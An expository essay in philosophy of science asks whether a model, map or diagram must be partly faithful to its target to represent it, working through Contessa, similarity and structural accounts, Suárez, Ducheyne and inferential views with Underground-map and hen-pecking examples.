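# Must a surrogate model be partly faithful to represent its target?

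## What it means to learn about one thing by studying another

Scientific representation is the relation between something scientists study directly, such as a model, a map, a laboratory animal or a test, and the part of the world they want to learn about. Nguyen and Frigg (2022), in *Scientific Representation*, describe a shipbuilder who must find out how powerful an engine an ocean liner needs. Guessing could be an expensive mistake, so the shipbuilder drags a small model of the ship through a tank of water, measures the resistance, and converts the result into a claim about the full-sized ship. The small model is called the vehicle, and the liner it represents is called the target.

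Philosophers of science disagree about how a surrogate must be related to its target in order to represent it. Chakravartty (2010), in *Informational versus functional theories of scientific representation*, sorts the positions into "informational" views, which focus on objective relations such as similarity or common structure, and "functional" views, which focus on the thinking people do with the surrogate. Part of the disagreement is about whether a surrogate has to get something right about its target, or whether it is enough that somebody can draw conclusions about the target from it, even if all those conclusions are false.

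### The logo and the map

The philosopher Chris Swoyer introduced the term "surrogative reasoning" in 1991 for using one object to learn about another. *Representation, Interpretation, and Surrogative Reasoning* (Contessa, 2007) gives the example of a visitor who gets off a train at Liverpool Street and has a hotel near Holborn. By studying a map of the London Underground for a minute or two, the visitor can learn about the trains themselves, including that westbound Central Line trains go to Holborn and that it is the fourth stop.

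The Underground's logo and map both stand for the network, or "denote" it, in Contessa's term. In principle anything can denote anything else, provided that a group of users agrees that it does, as "Au" denotes gold on the periodic table. But a user can also reason about the network from the map, which the logo doesn't allow. Contessa (2013), in *Models and Maps*, defines a surrogative inference as one whose only premise is about the vehicle (here, the map) and whose conclusion is about a distinct object, the target (here, the network).

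Such an inference is valid if it follows the user's rules for reading the vehicle. The ordinary rules for the Underground map let a reader infer from a red line between the circles marked Holborn and Bethnal Green that Central Line trains run between those stations. They don't let the reader infer anything from the two circles being three inches apart on the paper. They do let the reader infer that the network has no station named Louvre Rivoli, because no circle on the map has that name. Contessa requires the rules to be systematic, meaning that the result of applying a rule depends only on the state of the vehicle and the wording of the rule, not on who applies it or when. An instruction to look at the red line and conclude whatever comes to mind would not be systematic.

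A surrogative inference can be valid in this sense even if it leads from a true premise to a false conclusion, which a logically valid argument cannot do. The premise may describe the map perfectly while the conclusion is wrong about the trains. The inference is sound if it is valid and its conclusion is true of the target, or close enough to true for the purpose at hand. Contessa's example of "near enough" is a room described as 6 metres wide that measures 5.9, which is accurate enough for most conversations but not for fitting a six-metre bookshelf.

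According to Contessa, a vehicle is an epistemic representation of a target, for a given user, if and only if that user is able to perform valid surrogative inferences from it to the target. The map meets this condition, but the logo doesn't. Under this definition, no sheet of paper represents anything on its own, without a user. The user only has to be able to make the inferences, so a map that its owner never unfolds is still an epistemic representation of the network for that owner, provided that the owner could read it if necessary. Contessa explains this ability by the user's interpretation of the vehicle, that is, by which parts and properties of the network the user takes the marks on the paper to stand for.

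### How faithful is an old map?

Contessa then considers a map from the 1930s. No line on it runs directly from Euston to Oxford Circus, so a reader who follows the usual rules will infer that no direct train runs between them. That is now false, because Victoria Line trains do. The inference is still valid, because the rules for reading the map have not changed, but it is no longer sound. Many other inferences from the map are still sound.

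The example yields three degrees of faithfulness. A vehicle is completely faithful to its target if all the valid inferences from it are sound, partly faithful if only some are, and wholly unfaithful if none are. In all three cases the vehicle must already be an epistemic representation of the target. Contessa assumes for the sake of the example that the current map is completely faithful to today's network, while the 1930s map is partly faithful to it. For the 1930s network, the old map is completely faithful and the current one partly faithful, so a vehicle's faithfulness depends on which target it is used to represent.

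A map can be completely faithful without looking like its target, let alone duplicating it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* (2016, revised May 2026) treats the idea that a representation is a copy as a common misconception, and recalls stories by Lewis Carroll and Jorge Luis Borges in which cartographers draw a map as large as the country and people then abandon it. A faithful map can also be incomplete. The current Underground map gives no information about the distances between stations or their internal layout, but these omissions are not errors, because the rules for reading the map don't allow conclusions about such things.

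Contessa makes the point precise by distinguishing a representation's content from its scope. The content is the set of claims about the target that a user can validly infer from the vehicle. The scope is the range of questions that the content answers, rightly or wrongly. A representation is completely faithful if every claim in its content is true. It is complete, in a sense Contessa takes from the philosopher Mauricio Suárez, if, in addition, its content includes every truth about the target. Contessa doubts that any actual representation is complete; even a map on Carroll's scale would fall short. Scope and faithfulness can vary independently. Underground maps of the 1910s had a broader scope than later maps because they showed where stations lay geographically. The 1930s map and the current one have the same scope because readers can use either to answer the same questions, though the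 maps give conflicting answers about Euston and Oxford Circus.

Contessa shows that counting true conclusions cannot measure faithfulness, because a representation can yield infinitely many. From the 1930s map, for example, a reader can correctly infer that the network does not have 1,000 stations, that it does not have 1,001, and so on without end. Contessa therefore compares only representations of the same scope. One is strictly more faithful than another if it yields every truth that the other yields and at least one more, or if its false conclusions are closer to the truth. The current map is more faithful than the 1930s map in this sense. A postcard view of Rome and a street map of Rome differ too much in scope to be compared this way.

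The station counts also show how little a model needs to get right to be "partly faithful." Under Contessa's definition, one sound inference is enough, even if nobody cares about it. People who insist that a model must get something right probably have more in mind than the correct inference that London has no Louvre Rivoli station.

### Three questions in one "must"

The question of whether a vehicle must be at least partly faithful to its target leaves open what the faithfulness is needed for. Someone who asks it may want to know whether a vehicle must be partly faithful to represent its target at all, to represent it well, or for anyone to be justified in relying on the vehicle.

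If representing well means representing accurately, a model must be partly faithful to its target, but it is harder to say which features it must get right and how closely. For Nguyen and Frigg, this depends on how the model is used. An error of up to 5 millimetres is very small for an architect's model but makes a molecular model's prediction of a molecule's extension useless. Navigators and surveyors can still use Ptolemy's Earth-centred model of the heavens because it gives the positions of bodies in the night sky well enough, though it is a poor guide to why the planets appear where they do. Contessa likewise separates a representation's overall faithfulness from its faithfulness on the one matter a user cares about. One map of Rome may be less faithful than another overall but represent Trastevere better.

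Whether a user can reasonably rely on a model depends partly on what the user knows. *Models and Maps* opens with a parent who wants to find out how fast two young daughters would go down a hill on a toboggan before letting them try it. The usual model from mechanics is a box on a frictionless slope. A box that starts at rest from height *h* reaches the bottom at a speed of √(2*gh*), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. For a height of 10 metres and a *g* of 9.8 metres per second squared, the speed is 14 metres per second, or about 50 kilometres an hour. The model represents the toboggan run for the parent as soon as the parent takes the box to stand for the toboggan and the slope for the hill. If the parent then infers that the toboggan will reach 14 metres per second, the inference is valid, but the figure is almost certainly too high because snow and air slow a real toboggan down.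 A parent who knows about friction can still reasonably treat 50 kilometres an hour as an upper limit, provided the toboggan starts from rest.

The 1930s map works the same way. Contessa observes that knowledgeable travellers can still use it for many purposes, because they know that some of today's lines did not exist when it came out and so don't take a missing line to mean there is no train. An occasional tourist using the same map, which is no less faithful in their hands, lacks this knowledge and may make that mistake. Whether a conclusion is true is also a separate question from whether it is justified. Someone who picks up a current map at the station has good reason to trust it, even on the morning after a flood has closed a line. Someone who finds the old map in a drawer and mistakes it for a new one may reach Holborn by luck.

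Some would not separate reliance from representation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a proposal by Khalifa, Millson and Risjord that a model scientifically represents a target only if it yields scientifically justified conclusions about that target.

### Why error makes the question hard

The possibility of misrepresentation is a reason to hesitate before saying that a vehicle must be partly faithful to represent at all. In Contessa's example, Jack has never met Jill but has seen her portrait. The painter may have been mistaken about her looks or may have meant to deceive. Either way, the portrait can mislead Jack about Jill only if he is prepared to draw conclusions about her from it, and if he is, it already represents her for him. As Contessa puts it, "there is no misrepresentation without representation". Ordinary speech obscures this point because people sometimes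 use "represent" to mean "represent accurately", as when they complain that a bad portrait does not really represent its sitter.

Nguyen and Frigg hold that any account of how models represent must allow a model to represent its target inaccurately. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry sets the same condition. Simple accounts based on similarity have trouble meeting it, because they imply that a model unlike its target in the relevant respects doesn't represent it at all. J. J. Thomson's "plum pudding" model shows why the condition matters. It wrongly spread positive charge evenly throughout the atom. If that error had stopped the model from representing atoms, the model could not have been wrong about them.

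This rules out the view that representing requires complete faithfulness, but it does not obviously rule out the milder view that representing requires some. A defender of the milder view can accept that the 1930s map misrepresents today's network and that Thomson's model misrepresented the atom, and add that both got enough right to count as being about their targets. Nguyen and Frigg leave room for this reply in their historical examples, because they fault each model in a particular respect: Ptolemy's on the orbit of the Earth, Thomson's on the distribution of charge, and Fibonacci's model of population growth on the long run. Their closest example to total failure is invented. A shipbuilder without plans or measurements uses an empty barrel as a model of the liner and later finds that it has nothing like the liner's form. They say that the barrel still represents the ship. But a barrel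 is hollow and floats, and an opponent could say that this is why it seems to represent the ship.

So the dispute is over whether a surrogate model that gets nothing right about its target can still represent it. If it can, representation does not require faithfulness. Otherwise, the definition of representation must include a minimum degree of faithfulness and specify what that minimum is.

### What could settle it

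One way to test a definition of representation is to work out its consequences. A definition that cannot allow for error, or that makes every target represent its own model, has a serious problem, whatever its other merits. Several definitions may pass this test and disagree only about whether a wholly unfaithful model still represents its target. Judgements about cases can then help to choose between them. If scientists would still call a model a representation of its target after finding every conclusion from it to be false, that is strong evidence against requiring partial faithfulness. Such judgements are reliable only if they are made carefully, and Contessa suspects that many misunderstandings among philosophers come from confusing denotation, epistemic representation and faithful epistemic representation.

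A formal check can show whether a surrogate model could be wholly unfaithful to its target. Some rules for interpreting models let people draw conclusions about the target from features the model lacks as well as features it has. Such rules produce many claims, and perhaps those claims cannot all be false together. If so, every model interpreted by these rules is partly faithful, and a requirement of partial faithfulness excludes none of them.

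Comparing a physical stand-in with its target, such as a model hull with the ship or a laboratory animal with a patient, shows how many of the conclusions people drew about the target were true and whether they had good grounds for drawing them. This is evidence about the stand-in's accuracy and about people's reliance on it. A poor record does not show that the stand-in failed to represent its target, because a stand-in that misrepresented its target would have the same record.

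The same limit applies in artificial intelligence research, where researchers use small or specially trained models in place of the most capable systems, and test tasks in place of real work or real dangers. Evidence on accuracy is also harder to get in this field. The target may be a system that its developer keeps private or has not yet built, or a harm that nobody wants to cause just to measure it, so people may have to decide how far to rely on the stand-in before they can compare it with the target.

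## Definitions that require likeness or shared structure

One traditional view is that one thing represents another because the two are alike. Nguyen and Frigg, in their Stanford Encyclopedia entry, trace this view back at least to Plato's *Republic*. It suits scientific models because likeness can explain how we learn from them. A shipbuilder can learn about an ocean liner from a model hull if the two share the properties that matter for resistance in water. A model that is like its target is presumably faithful to it in some respect, but how faithful it must be depends on the kind of likeness a definition requires.

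In a test case with three hens, hen *a* pecks *b* and *c*, and hen *b* pecks *c*. An observer draws a diagram with three dots, 1, 2 and 3, which stand for *a*, *b* and *c* in that order. An arrow from one dot to another means that the first hen pecks the second, and a missing arrow means that she doesn't. A reader can use the diagram to answer all six questions about whether one hen pecks another. Here are four diagrams the observer might draw.

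| Diagram | Arrows | Correct answers out of six |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 1→2, 2→3, 1→3 | 6 |
| Incomplete | 1→2, 2→3 | 5 |
| Distorted | 1→2, 2→3, 3→1 | 4 |
| Reversed | 2→1, 3→2, 3→1 | 0 |

### Similarity

The weakest definition is that a model *M* represents a target *T* if and only if *M* is similar to *T*, where two things are similar if they share a property. Any two things share some property, so the definition allows for error only because it lets anything represent anything else. All four diagrams represent the hens, however many arrows are wrong, but so does a bus timetable, and the hens represent the timetable.

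The philosopher Ronald Giere proposed in 1988 that anyone who claims a model is similar to its target should specify the "respects and degrees". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* recounts his example of a Newtonian model of two particles that attract each other. The respects are the positions and velocities of the earth and the moon, and the degree is that the model's values are "very close" to the real ones. Under the revised definition, *M* represents *T* if and only if the two are similar in the relevant respects and to the relevant degree.

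For the hens, suppose the relevant respect is agreement between arrows and pecks, and the relevant degree is at least four correct answers in six. The incomplete and distorted diagrams then represent the flock, but the reversed one doesn't. This illustrates the view that a model may be wrong about its target but not wrong about everything. The result depends on the threshold, since raising it from four to five would mean that the distorted diagram doesn't represent the flock at all, rather than representing it poorly.

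Michael Weisberg has tried to make degrees of similarity exact. Weisberg (2012), in *Getting Serious about Similarity*, builds on the work of the psychologist Amos Tversky, who compared things by counting the features they share and the features they don't. In a simplified form, the score is

f(M∩T) / [f(M∩T) + α·f(M−T) + β·f(T−M)],

where M∩T contains the shared features, M−T those that only the model has, and T−M those that only the target has. The function *f* adds up the features according to their importance, and α and β set the penalty for each kind of mismatch. One difficulty, which Nguyen and Frigg credit to Wendy Parker, is that models often have nearly the same property as their targets and not exactly the same one. A red phone box and a red London bus are alike in colour even if the shades differ, but a count of identical features would put the two shades down as a mismatch.

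### Shared structure

Other philosophers have preferred relations that mathematics already defines. Their approach grew out of the "semantic view" of scientific theories, on which a theory is a collection of models, not a set of sentences. A structure here is a set of objects *U* with relations *R* on it, written ⟨*U*, *R*⟩. Only the number of objects matters, not what they are. A relation is just the set of ordered pairs (or longer sequences) for which it holds. The flock's structure is the set {*a*, *b*, *c*} with the relation *P* = {(*a*,*b*), (*b*,*c*), (*a*,*c*)}. The accurate diagram's structure is {1, 2, 3} with *R* = {(1,2), (2,3), (1,3)}.

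An isomorphism is a function *f* that pairs each dot with a different hen, leaves no hen out, and preserves the relation in both directions, so that *R*(*x*,*y*) if and only if *P*(*f*(*x*),*f*(*y*)). On the strictest structural definition, a model represents its target if and only if their structures are isomorphic. Nguyen and Frigg note that few people have explicitly defended it, and that critics extrapolated it from the semantic view.

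The accurate diagram is isomorphic to the flock. The incomplete diagram isn't, because it has too few arrows, and neither is the distorted one, because its arrows run in a circle and the pecking order doesn't. The reversed diagram is isomorphic to the flock, because pairing dot 3 with hen *a*, dot 2 with *b* and dot 1 with *c* matches every arrow to a peck. So if the definition requires only that some isomorphism exist, it excludes a diagram with one wrong arrow but accepts one on which every arrow is wrong. Requiring the pairing the observer intended would exclude the reversed diagram too, but it would bring the observer's intentions into a definition that mentioned only the two structures.

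A homomorphism is less demanding. It is a function *h* from the model's objects to the target's such that if *R*(*x*,*y*), then *P*(*h*(*x*),*h*(*y*)). The converse need not hold, two dots may stand for the same hen, and some hens may have no dot. The incomplete diagram passes on the intended pairing because both of its arrows correspond to real pecks. The distorted diagram still fails on that pairing because *c* does not peck *a*, and it fails on every other assignment of dots to hens. The reversed diagram fails on the intended pairing and succeeds on the other one, as before. A diagram with no arrows meets the condition trivially.

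Homomorphisms can also run from the target to the model. Every peck then has an arrow, so a missing arrow reliably indicates that there is no peck, but some arrows may be spurious. Swoyer's Δ/Ψ-morphisms map the target to the model, but let the user choose the direction in which each relation is preserved. If a relation is in the set Δ, then whenever it holds in the target, its counterpart holds in the model. If a relation is in the set Ψ, then whenever its counterpart holds in the model, it holds in the target. If pecking is in Ψ alone, the incomplete diagram qualifies, because each of its arrows is correct and a missing arrow doesn't imply that there is no peck. If pecking is in both sets, a single omission disqualifies the diagram. On the intended pairing, the distorted and reversed diagrams fail whichever set pecking is in.

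Partial isomorphism, which Newton da Costa, Steven French and Otávio Bueno developed, deals with gaps differently. As Ducheyne (2011) explains in *Scientific Representations as Limiting Cases*, each relation *R* becomes a triple ⟨*R*₁, *R*₂, *R*₃⟩. *R*₁ contains the pairs for which the relation holds, *R*₂ those for which it doesn't, and *R*₃ those for which the question is open. Suppose the observer has never seen hens *a* and *c* together. Then *R*₁ = {(1,2), (2,3)}, *R*₃ = {(1,3), (3,1)}, and *R*₂ contains the other five of the nine possible pairs, including each dot paired with itself. The standard scientific illustration is the billiard-ball model of a gas. The balls' mass and velocity stand for the mass and velocity of the gas particles, their colours stand for nothing, and scientists don't yet know whether some of their other features stand for anything.

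As Ducheyne states the definition, two partial structures are partially isomorphic if some partial substructure of one is isomorphic to some partial substructure of the other. Taken literally, this is very easy to satisfy. The distorted diagram qualifies because dots 1 and 2 match hens *a* and *b*. Even the reversed diagram qualifies, since a single dot with no arrow to itself matches a single hen that doesn't peck herself. A stricter version keeps all the objects and requires *R*₁ to match *R*₁ and *R*₂ to match *R*₂, with the same pairs left open on both sides. It admits the incomplete diagram if the observer treats the gap as an open question, but it excludes the distorted one. The literal version therefore requires almost no faithfulness, while the stricter one requires every definite claim in the model to be true.

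### Suárez's objections

Suárez (2003), in *Scientific Representation: Against Similarity and Isomorphism*, attacks theories that reduce representation to facts about the model and the target and treat scientists' purposes as inessential. He argues against two definitions: that a model represents whatever it is similar to, and that it represents whatever its structure is isomorphic to. Poznic (2015), in *Representation and Similarity*, goes through these arguments one by one.

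The logical argument is that representation, unlike likeness, has a direction. Velázquez's portrait of Pope Innocent X represents the Pope, but the Pope doesn't represent the portrait, and the portrait doesn't represent itself. Similarity, as people ordinarily define it, runs both ways, and everything is similar to itself. Isomorphism has both features too, and if *A* is isomorphic to *B* and *B* to *C*, then *A* is isomorphic to *C*. But according to Suárez, Francis Bacon's variation on the Velázquez represents the painting and not the Pope.

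Choosing a different relation solves only part of the problem. Perhaps similarity need not hold in both directions, since participants in Tversky's studies judged North Korea to be more similar to China than China is to North Korea. A homomorphism certainly need not. But every structure is homomorphic to itself, so each diagram would still represent itself.

Likeness is also too common to be enough for representation. Hilary Putnam imagined an ant that crawls across a patch of sand and happens to leave a trail resembling Winston Churchill. The ant has never seen Churchill and didn't intend to draw him. Someone might later see the trail as a picture of Churchill, but according to Putnam the trail itself doesn't represent him. Shared structure is just as common. Nguyen and Frigg point out that a pendulum has the same mathematical structure as a certain electric circuit, and that mathematicians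 studied non-Euclidean geometries long before Einstein used them to describe spacetime. If isomorphism were enough, Riemann's geometry would already have represented spacetime before Einstein applied it.

Suárez's argument from misrepresentation, which Poznic splits in two, bears most directly on faithfulness. The first part concerns mistaken targets. If a stranger happens to look like the Pope in the portrait, a viewer who takes the portrait to be of the stranger is mistaken, but the similarity definition implies that the viewer is right. The second part concerns inaccuracy, which is a problem for the simple similarity definition and a more severe one for isomorphism. Isomorphism requires an exact match, so the incomplete and distorted diagrams would not be diagrams of the flock at all.

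Suárez grants that a definition based on similarity can accommodate models that leave things out, such as a frictionless plane, because the model and the target still share other properties. But he objects that a definition that refers only to shared properties gives no guidance on how far off a model's values may be, as when Newtonian mechanics gives slightly wrong values for the planets' motions.

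He also argues that likeness isn't necessary. Picasso's *Guernica* has no easily identified likeness to the things it is about, and an equation, as marks on paper, is very unlike a physical process. Finally, he points out that scientists use a variety of relations. An engineer may reason from a scale model to a bridge by their similarity, and from a graph to the same bridge by their shared structure. Suárez concludes that likeness is a common "means" of representation, which scientists use to reason about the target, but that it isn't what makes a model represent the target.

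Another difficulty affects only the structural definitions. Isomorphism relates one structure to another, but a flock of hens is not a mathematical structure. One proposal is that models represent data, such as the observer's record of which hens pecked which, but the observer wanted to know about the hens themselves. If the flock itself is said to have a structure, it has many, since the hens can also be ordered by age or by arrival at the trough. A related worry, Newman's objection, is that any collection with enough members can be given any structure. Poznic suggests that the hens "exemplify" the structure in the record and that the model represents them through that structure.

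### Replies on behalf of likeness

Bartels (2006), in *Defending the Structural Concept of Representation*, defends homomorphism but limits its role. A homomorphism makes a model a *potential* representation and thereby settles its content, while somebody's intention or a causal connection determines its actual target. The ant's trail could then have been a picture of Churchill, but nothing connects it to him. This account also explains why the diagram represents the hens and not the reverse, since the observer intended the diagram to represent them.

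Bartels uses the same division to explain error. The distorted diagram's content is a flock that pecks in a circle, but the observer uses it to represent these hens, which don't, so it misrepresents them. Pero and Suárez (2016), in *Varieties of Misrepresentation and Homomorphism*, dispute Bartels's claim that a suitably weakened homomorphism would leave room for misrepresentation. They argue that homomorphism is not the right condition for distinguishing misrepresentation from both accurate representation and the absence of representation.

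The hen example shows why the reply is hard to complete. If the diagram has to be homomorphic to the flock it is about, the distorted diagram doesn't represent that flock, and the objection stands. If it only has to be homomorphic to some possible flock, both the distorted diagram and the reversed one represent the hens. In that case, the observer's aim makes each diagram a representation of these hens, and no likeness to the actual hens is necessary.

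Bueno and French answered Suárez in 2011 with partial structures. Nguyen and Frigg report that this answer works when a model omits a relation that the target has, because the modeller can leave that relation open, which removes the mismatch. Following Christopher Pincock, they find it much less clear that the answer works when a model distorts its target. An arrow from 3 to 1 is a definite claim that *c* pecks *a*. The observer could avoid the mismatch by moving that pair into the open set, but this would withdraw the claim and produce a different diagram. Many scientific models are deliberate distortions. Some models in statistical mechanics contain infinitely many particles, and in the Newtonian model of the solar system the sun is a perfect sphere.

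Poznic concedes that likeness is not sufficient for representation but argues that Suárez has not shown it to be unnecessary. For quantities, he allows a margin of error, much as Contessa does for the room described as 6 metres wide. A Newtonian prediction is close enough for many purposes, and the research question determines how close it has to be and in which respects. He sets *Guernica* aside because it isn't science. French had made a similar point in *A Model-Theoretic Account of Representation* (2003), warning that examples from art need care because works of art and scientific theories differ. Poznic also replies that scientists use equations to specify a mathematical structure, which may well be similar to the target even though the written symbols are not.

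Poznic's positive argument is that it would be "a miracle" if people could reach correct claims about a target from a model that was not similar to it. This is plausible, and it explains why an accurate model must be like its target in the respects that matter, and perhaps why anyone is justified in trusting it. But it doesn't show that a model from which people draw only false conclusions fails to be about its target. Poznic says in a footnote that the scientific representation he has in mind is neither Contessa's epistemic representation nor the faithful kind, so he and Contessa are defining different notions. If relevant similarity is necessary for Poznic's notion, the reversed diagram isn't a scientific representation of the flock, even for an observer who can read every arrow.

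### A likeness that somebody proposes

Suárez thought that weakened versions of these theories would probably succeed only if they stopped trying to define representation without mentioning users. In Giere's later account, a person uses a model to represent a target by proposing, for some purpose, a "theoretical hypothesis", which states that the model is similar to the target in certain respects and to certain degrees. Bas van Fraassen likewise added users to the structural account. He held that nothing represents anything unless someone uses, makes or takes it to do so, and that the user may propose that an isomorphism holds.

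Ducheyne gives an everyday example. Someone wants to know roughly how much space 3,000 packs of cigarettes will take up, but has only a deck of cards to measure. The calculation is easy if one deck stands for one pack. Decks of cards were about the size of cigarette packs before anybody compared them, but the deck doesn't represent the pack until somebody proposes that they match in volume.

This deals with most of Suárez's objections. The ant proposes nothing, so it does not represent anything. Representation has a direction because the observer uses the diagram to propose something about the hens, not the other way round. A model can misrepresent because a hypothesis can be false. All four diagrams, including the reversed one, now represent the flock, provided that the observer proposes that each one matches it.

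Nguyen and Frigg conclude that the user, and no longer likeness, makes the model a representation, and that likeness has become either a style of representing or a standard of accuracy. A variation on the example supports this. Suppose the observer draws the accurate diagram on Monday, and overnight the hens fight and completely reverse their pecking order. On Tuesday the diagram and the observer's hypothesis are unchanged, but all six answers are wrong. The diagram is still about those hens, so the observer will have to redraw it. The likeness between arrows and pecks has gone from perfect to nil, but this has changed only the diagram's accuracy.

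A defender could reply that likeness is still part of the definition, because the user has to propose a likeness rather than some other relation. But Giere called similarity "the most important way, but probably not the only way" in which models represent. A chemist who sees litmus paper turn red in a liquid concludes that the liquid is acidic, not that it is red. If proposals of that kind count too, likeness is only one of the things a user may propose. And even if only likenesses count, the definition just requires somebody to propose one, whether or not it exists.

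The repaired definition also has problems. It defines representation in terms of an agent using a model "to represent" a target, so it relies on a prior understanding of what representing is. It also doesn't apply straightforwardly to models of the ether, since there is no ether for a hypothesis to be about. Toon (2012), in *Similarity and Scientific Representation*, thinks the appeal to scientists is a promising way to defend the similarity view but argues that Giere's version doesn't capture what scientists do when they use a model to represent the world. None of these objections is a reason to reinstate the requirement that the model actually resemble its target.

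Likeness fits better as a condition on successful representation than on representation itself. Ghins argues in *The structural view of representation* that a transfer of structure from the target to its representation is necessary, but not sufficient, for the representation to succeed, and hence for it to be correct. This allows the reversed diagram to be an unsuccessful representation. Chakravartty's suggestion that accounts based on likeness and on use are complementary also fits this view, because likeness helps explain why one model is a better choice than another. But likeness is disputable even as a standard of accuracy. If every difference between model and target is an error, then the perfectly spherical sun is just a mistake, and it is hard to see what such idealisations contribute to science.

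### Ducheyne's limiting cases

Ducheyne puts idealisation at the centre of his definition. He objects that likeness, even with a user added, cannot separate scientific representation from other kinds. Louis François Roubiliac's statue of Isaac Newton resembles Newton's face in certain respects and to a certain degree, and its features are partially isomorphic to his, but it is not a scientific representation. Ducheyne thinks the missing element is an account of how scientists arrive at claims of likeness, by leaving some things out of the model and deliberately altering others.

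He therefore defines a "pragmatic limiting case". A model *M* is a pragmatic limiting case of a target *T* for a purpose *P* if and only if it meets four conditions:

1. The relations in *M* describe an ideal state of affairs, in which other factors are constant or absent.
2. In that ideal state some relation *r* holds exactly, and *r* is the sort of relation whose presence people can check empirically.
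3. *r* holds approximately in *T*, relative to *P*.
4. On that basis the user asserts a one-to-one correspondence between the objects and relations of *M* and those of *T*.

A model represents its target scientifically, in his view, if and only if it is a pragmatic limiting case of it for some purpose.

Ducheyne's main example is the moon. Physicists can model its orbit as a single body moving uniformly in a circle around an empty centre of force. The model ignores the sun's pull and the moon's pull on the earth. In the model, Kepler's area law holds exactly, so the line from the centre to the body sweeps out equal areas in equal times. For the real moon, the law holds only approximately because other forces disturb the orbit. According to Ducheyne, this approximate agreement explains why anyone takes the body to stand for the moon and the empty centre for the centre of the earth, which Contessa's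 account does not explain.

The third condition requires partial truth. Only one relation that holds exactly in the model has to hold at least approximately in the target, but if none does, the model isn't a limiting case of the target and doesn't scientifically represent it. Thomson's atom could meet this condition, because the positive and negative charges in the model cancel exactly and ordinary atoms are electrically neutral. Ducheyne says that his account allows for misrepresentation, but his examples are idealisations that are wrong in some respects and approximately right in others: a spherical earth, a pendulum without air resistance, and a population that mates at random and doesn't evolve. A model that was wrong in every respect would fall outside his definition.

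He calls the definition clearly sufficient for scientific representation, and necessary as well if all scientific representations assume such ideal conditions. But he also wants to keep the question of what makes a model represent separate from the question of what makes it accurate, and the third condition makes this difficult. He treats whether *r* holds closely enough for the purpose at hand as a question of accuracy, but his definition of representation already requires *r* to hold approximately for that purpose. In his own pendulum example, a weight on a massless cord of length *l*, with period 2π√(*l*/*g*), is a perfectly good model of a real pendulum for a beginners' class. Engineers with stricter requirements may need the formula 2π√(*I*/(*mgh*)), which uses the moment of inertia *I*, the total mass *m* and the distance *h* from the pivot to the centre of mass to account for how the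 mass is distributed. If the simple formula isn't close enough for the engineers, then by the letter of the definition the simple model doesn't scientifically represent the pendulum for their purpose at all, rather than representing it inaccurately.

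## Definitions that require only inference

Other definitions start from how people use a vehicle and what they infer from it. The least demanding requires only that somebody decide what the vehicle stands for, and the most demanding requires conclusions that scientists are justified in drawing. None mentions likeness or explicitly requires any conclusion to be true. Even so, the most demanding one excludes at least some wholly unfaithful models.

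### Representation by decision

Craig Callender and Jonathan Cohen argued in 2006 that scientific representation poses no special problem. According to Nguyen and Frigg, Callender and Cohen hold that all representation derives from one basic kind, mental representation. How thoughts come to be about things is a question for the philosophy of mind. Everything else, including paintings and scientific models, represents because people who already have such thoughts decide that it does. A salt shaker can represent Madagascar if somebody stipulates that it does. Nguyen and Frigg call the resulting definition "Stipulative Fiat": a model represents a target if and only if a user of the model stipulates that it does.

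One objection is that stipulating may not be so easy. Lewis Carroll's Humpty Dumpty claims to mean "a nice knockdown argument" by "glory", and many philosophers of language doubt that he can. But even if a stipulation succeeds, it doesn't explain how anyone learns about the target. A diner who accepts that the salt shaker represents Madagascar can examine it without learning anything about the island. To infer that Madagascar is east of Mozambique because the shaker is to the right of the pepper mill, the diner also needs the pepper mill to stand for Mozambique and "to the right of" to stand for "east of", and the original stipulation covered neither.

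Callender and Cohen accept that some vehicles are more useful than others, but they treat usefulness as a practical matter, separate from whether a vehicle represents. Nguyen and Frigg answer that surrogative inference still needs an explanation, even if it is a practical matter.

Callender and Cohen's definition by stipulation requires no faithfulness, since a user can stipulate that a model represents a target even if every conclusion drawn from it is false. But the definition also covers vehicles that yield no conclusions at all. A salt shaker stipulated to represent Madagascar is neither faithful nor unfaithful to it, because the salt shaker alone yields no conclusions about Madagascar that could be true or false. The definition is close to what Contessa calls denotation. The dispute about faithfulness concerns vehicles that people can reason with, so a definition that bears on it must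 require more than a user's stipulation.

### Hughes and Suárez

R. I. G. Hughes proposed in 1997 that scientific representation has three parts: denotation, demonstration and interpretation. The toboggan example from *Models and Maps* illustrates them. The parent takes the box to stand for the toboggan and the slope for the hill (denotation), works out the box's speed at the bottom (demonstration), and reads the result as a claim about the toboggan (interpretation). The calculated speed is too high for a real toboggan, but the parent has still completed all three steps. Hughes's scheme therefore allows a model to be wrong, and none of the steps requires any of the resulting claims to be true.

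In *An Inferential Conception of Scientific Representation* (2004), Suárez regards Hughes's scheme as the closest to his own but has two objections. Hughes requires that somebody actually carry out the demonstration, whereas Suárez thinks it is enough that somebody could. Suárez also objects that if denotation is a relation to a real thing, a picture of a unicorn cannot represent in the same sense as a picture of a horse. He wants an account on which the two differ only in whether the target exists.

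His own account consists of two necessary conditions. A vehicle *A* represents a target *B* only if:

1. the "representational force" of *A* points towards *B*, and
2. *A* allows competent and informed people to draw specific inferences about *B*.

Representational force is a vehicle's capacity to lead such people to think of the target, and it depends on how people intend to use the vehicle. One user may use a spiral staircase to represent the mechanics of a spring, and another may use it to represent the structure of DNA. The word "specific" in the second condition excludes anything that an arbitrary sign could convey equally well. For example, people can learn a good deal about the Forth Rail Bridge from an engineer's drawing of it, but if the drawing served as an emblem of Edinburgh, they could learn no more about the city from it than from any other emblem.

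Suárez illustrates the second condition with two pens on a sheet of paper. If the pens stand for ships and the paper for the sea, a user can infer from the pens' movements that the ships' paths may cross and the ships may collide. If the pens stand for the sea and the paper for the ships, the user cannot infer that two ships may collide. Both arrangements are equally easy to stipulate, but the first is more informative.

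The inferences have to be correct, but Suárez uses "correct" to mean what Contessa means by "valid". His example is a photograph of himself waving a Union Jack at a parade for the Queen. A competent viewer may infer that he is British, which is false, without any mistake in reasoning. Suárez states that the second condition does not require even approximate truth.

A wholly unfaithful model can therefore meet both conditions. This doesn't establish that it represents its target, because Suárez offers no sufficient conditions and thinks that no general ones exist. He expects some stronger condition, such as similarity or isomorphism, to hold in each particular case. Somebody who favours partial faithfulness could try to reintroduce it as one of these stronger conditions, but it would then be a feature of particular cases rather than a general requirement, and Suárez's stated aim is to explain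 what makes something a representation "however incomplete or inaccurate".

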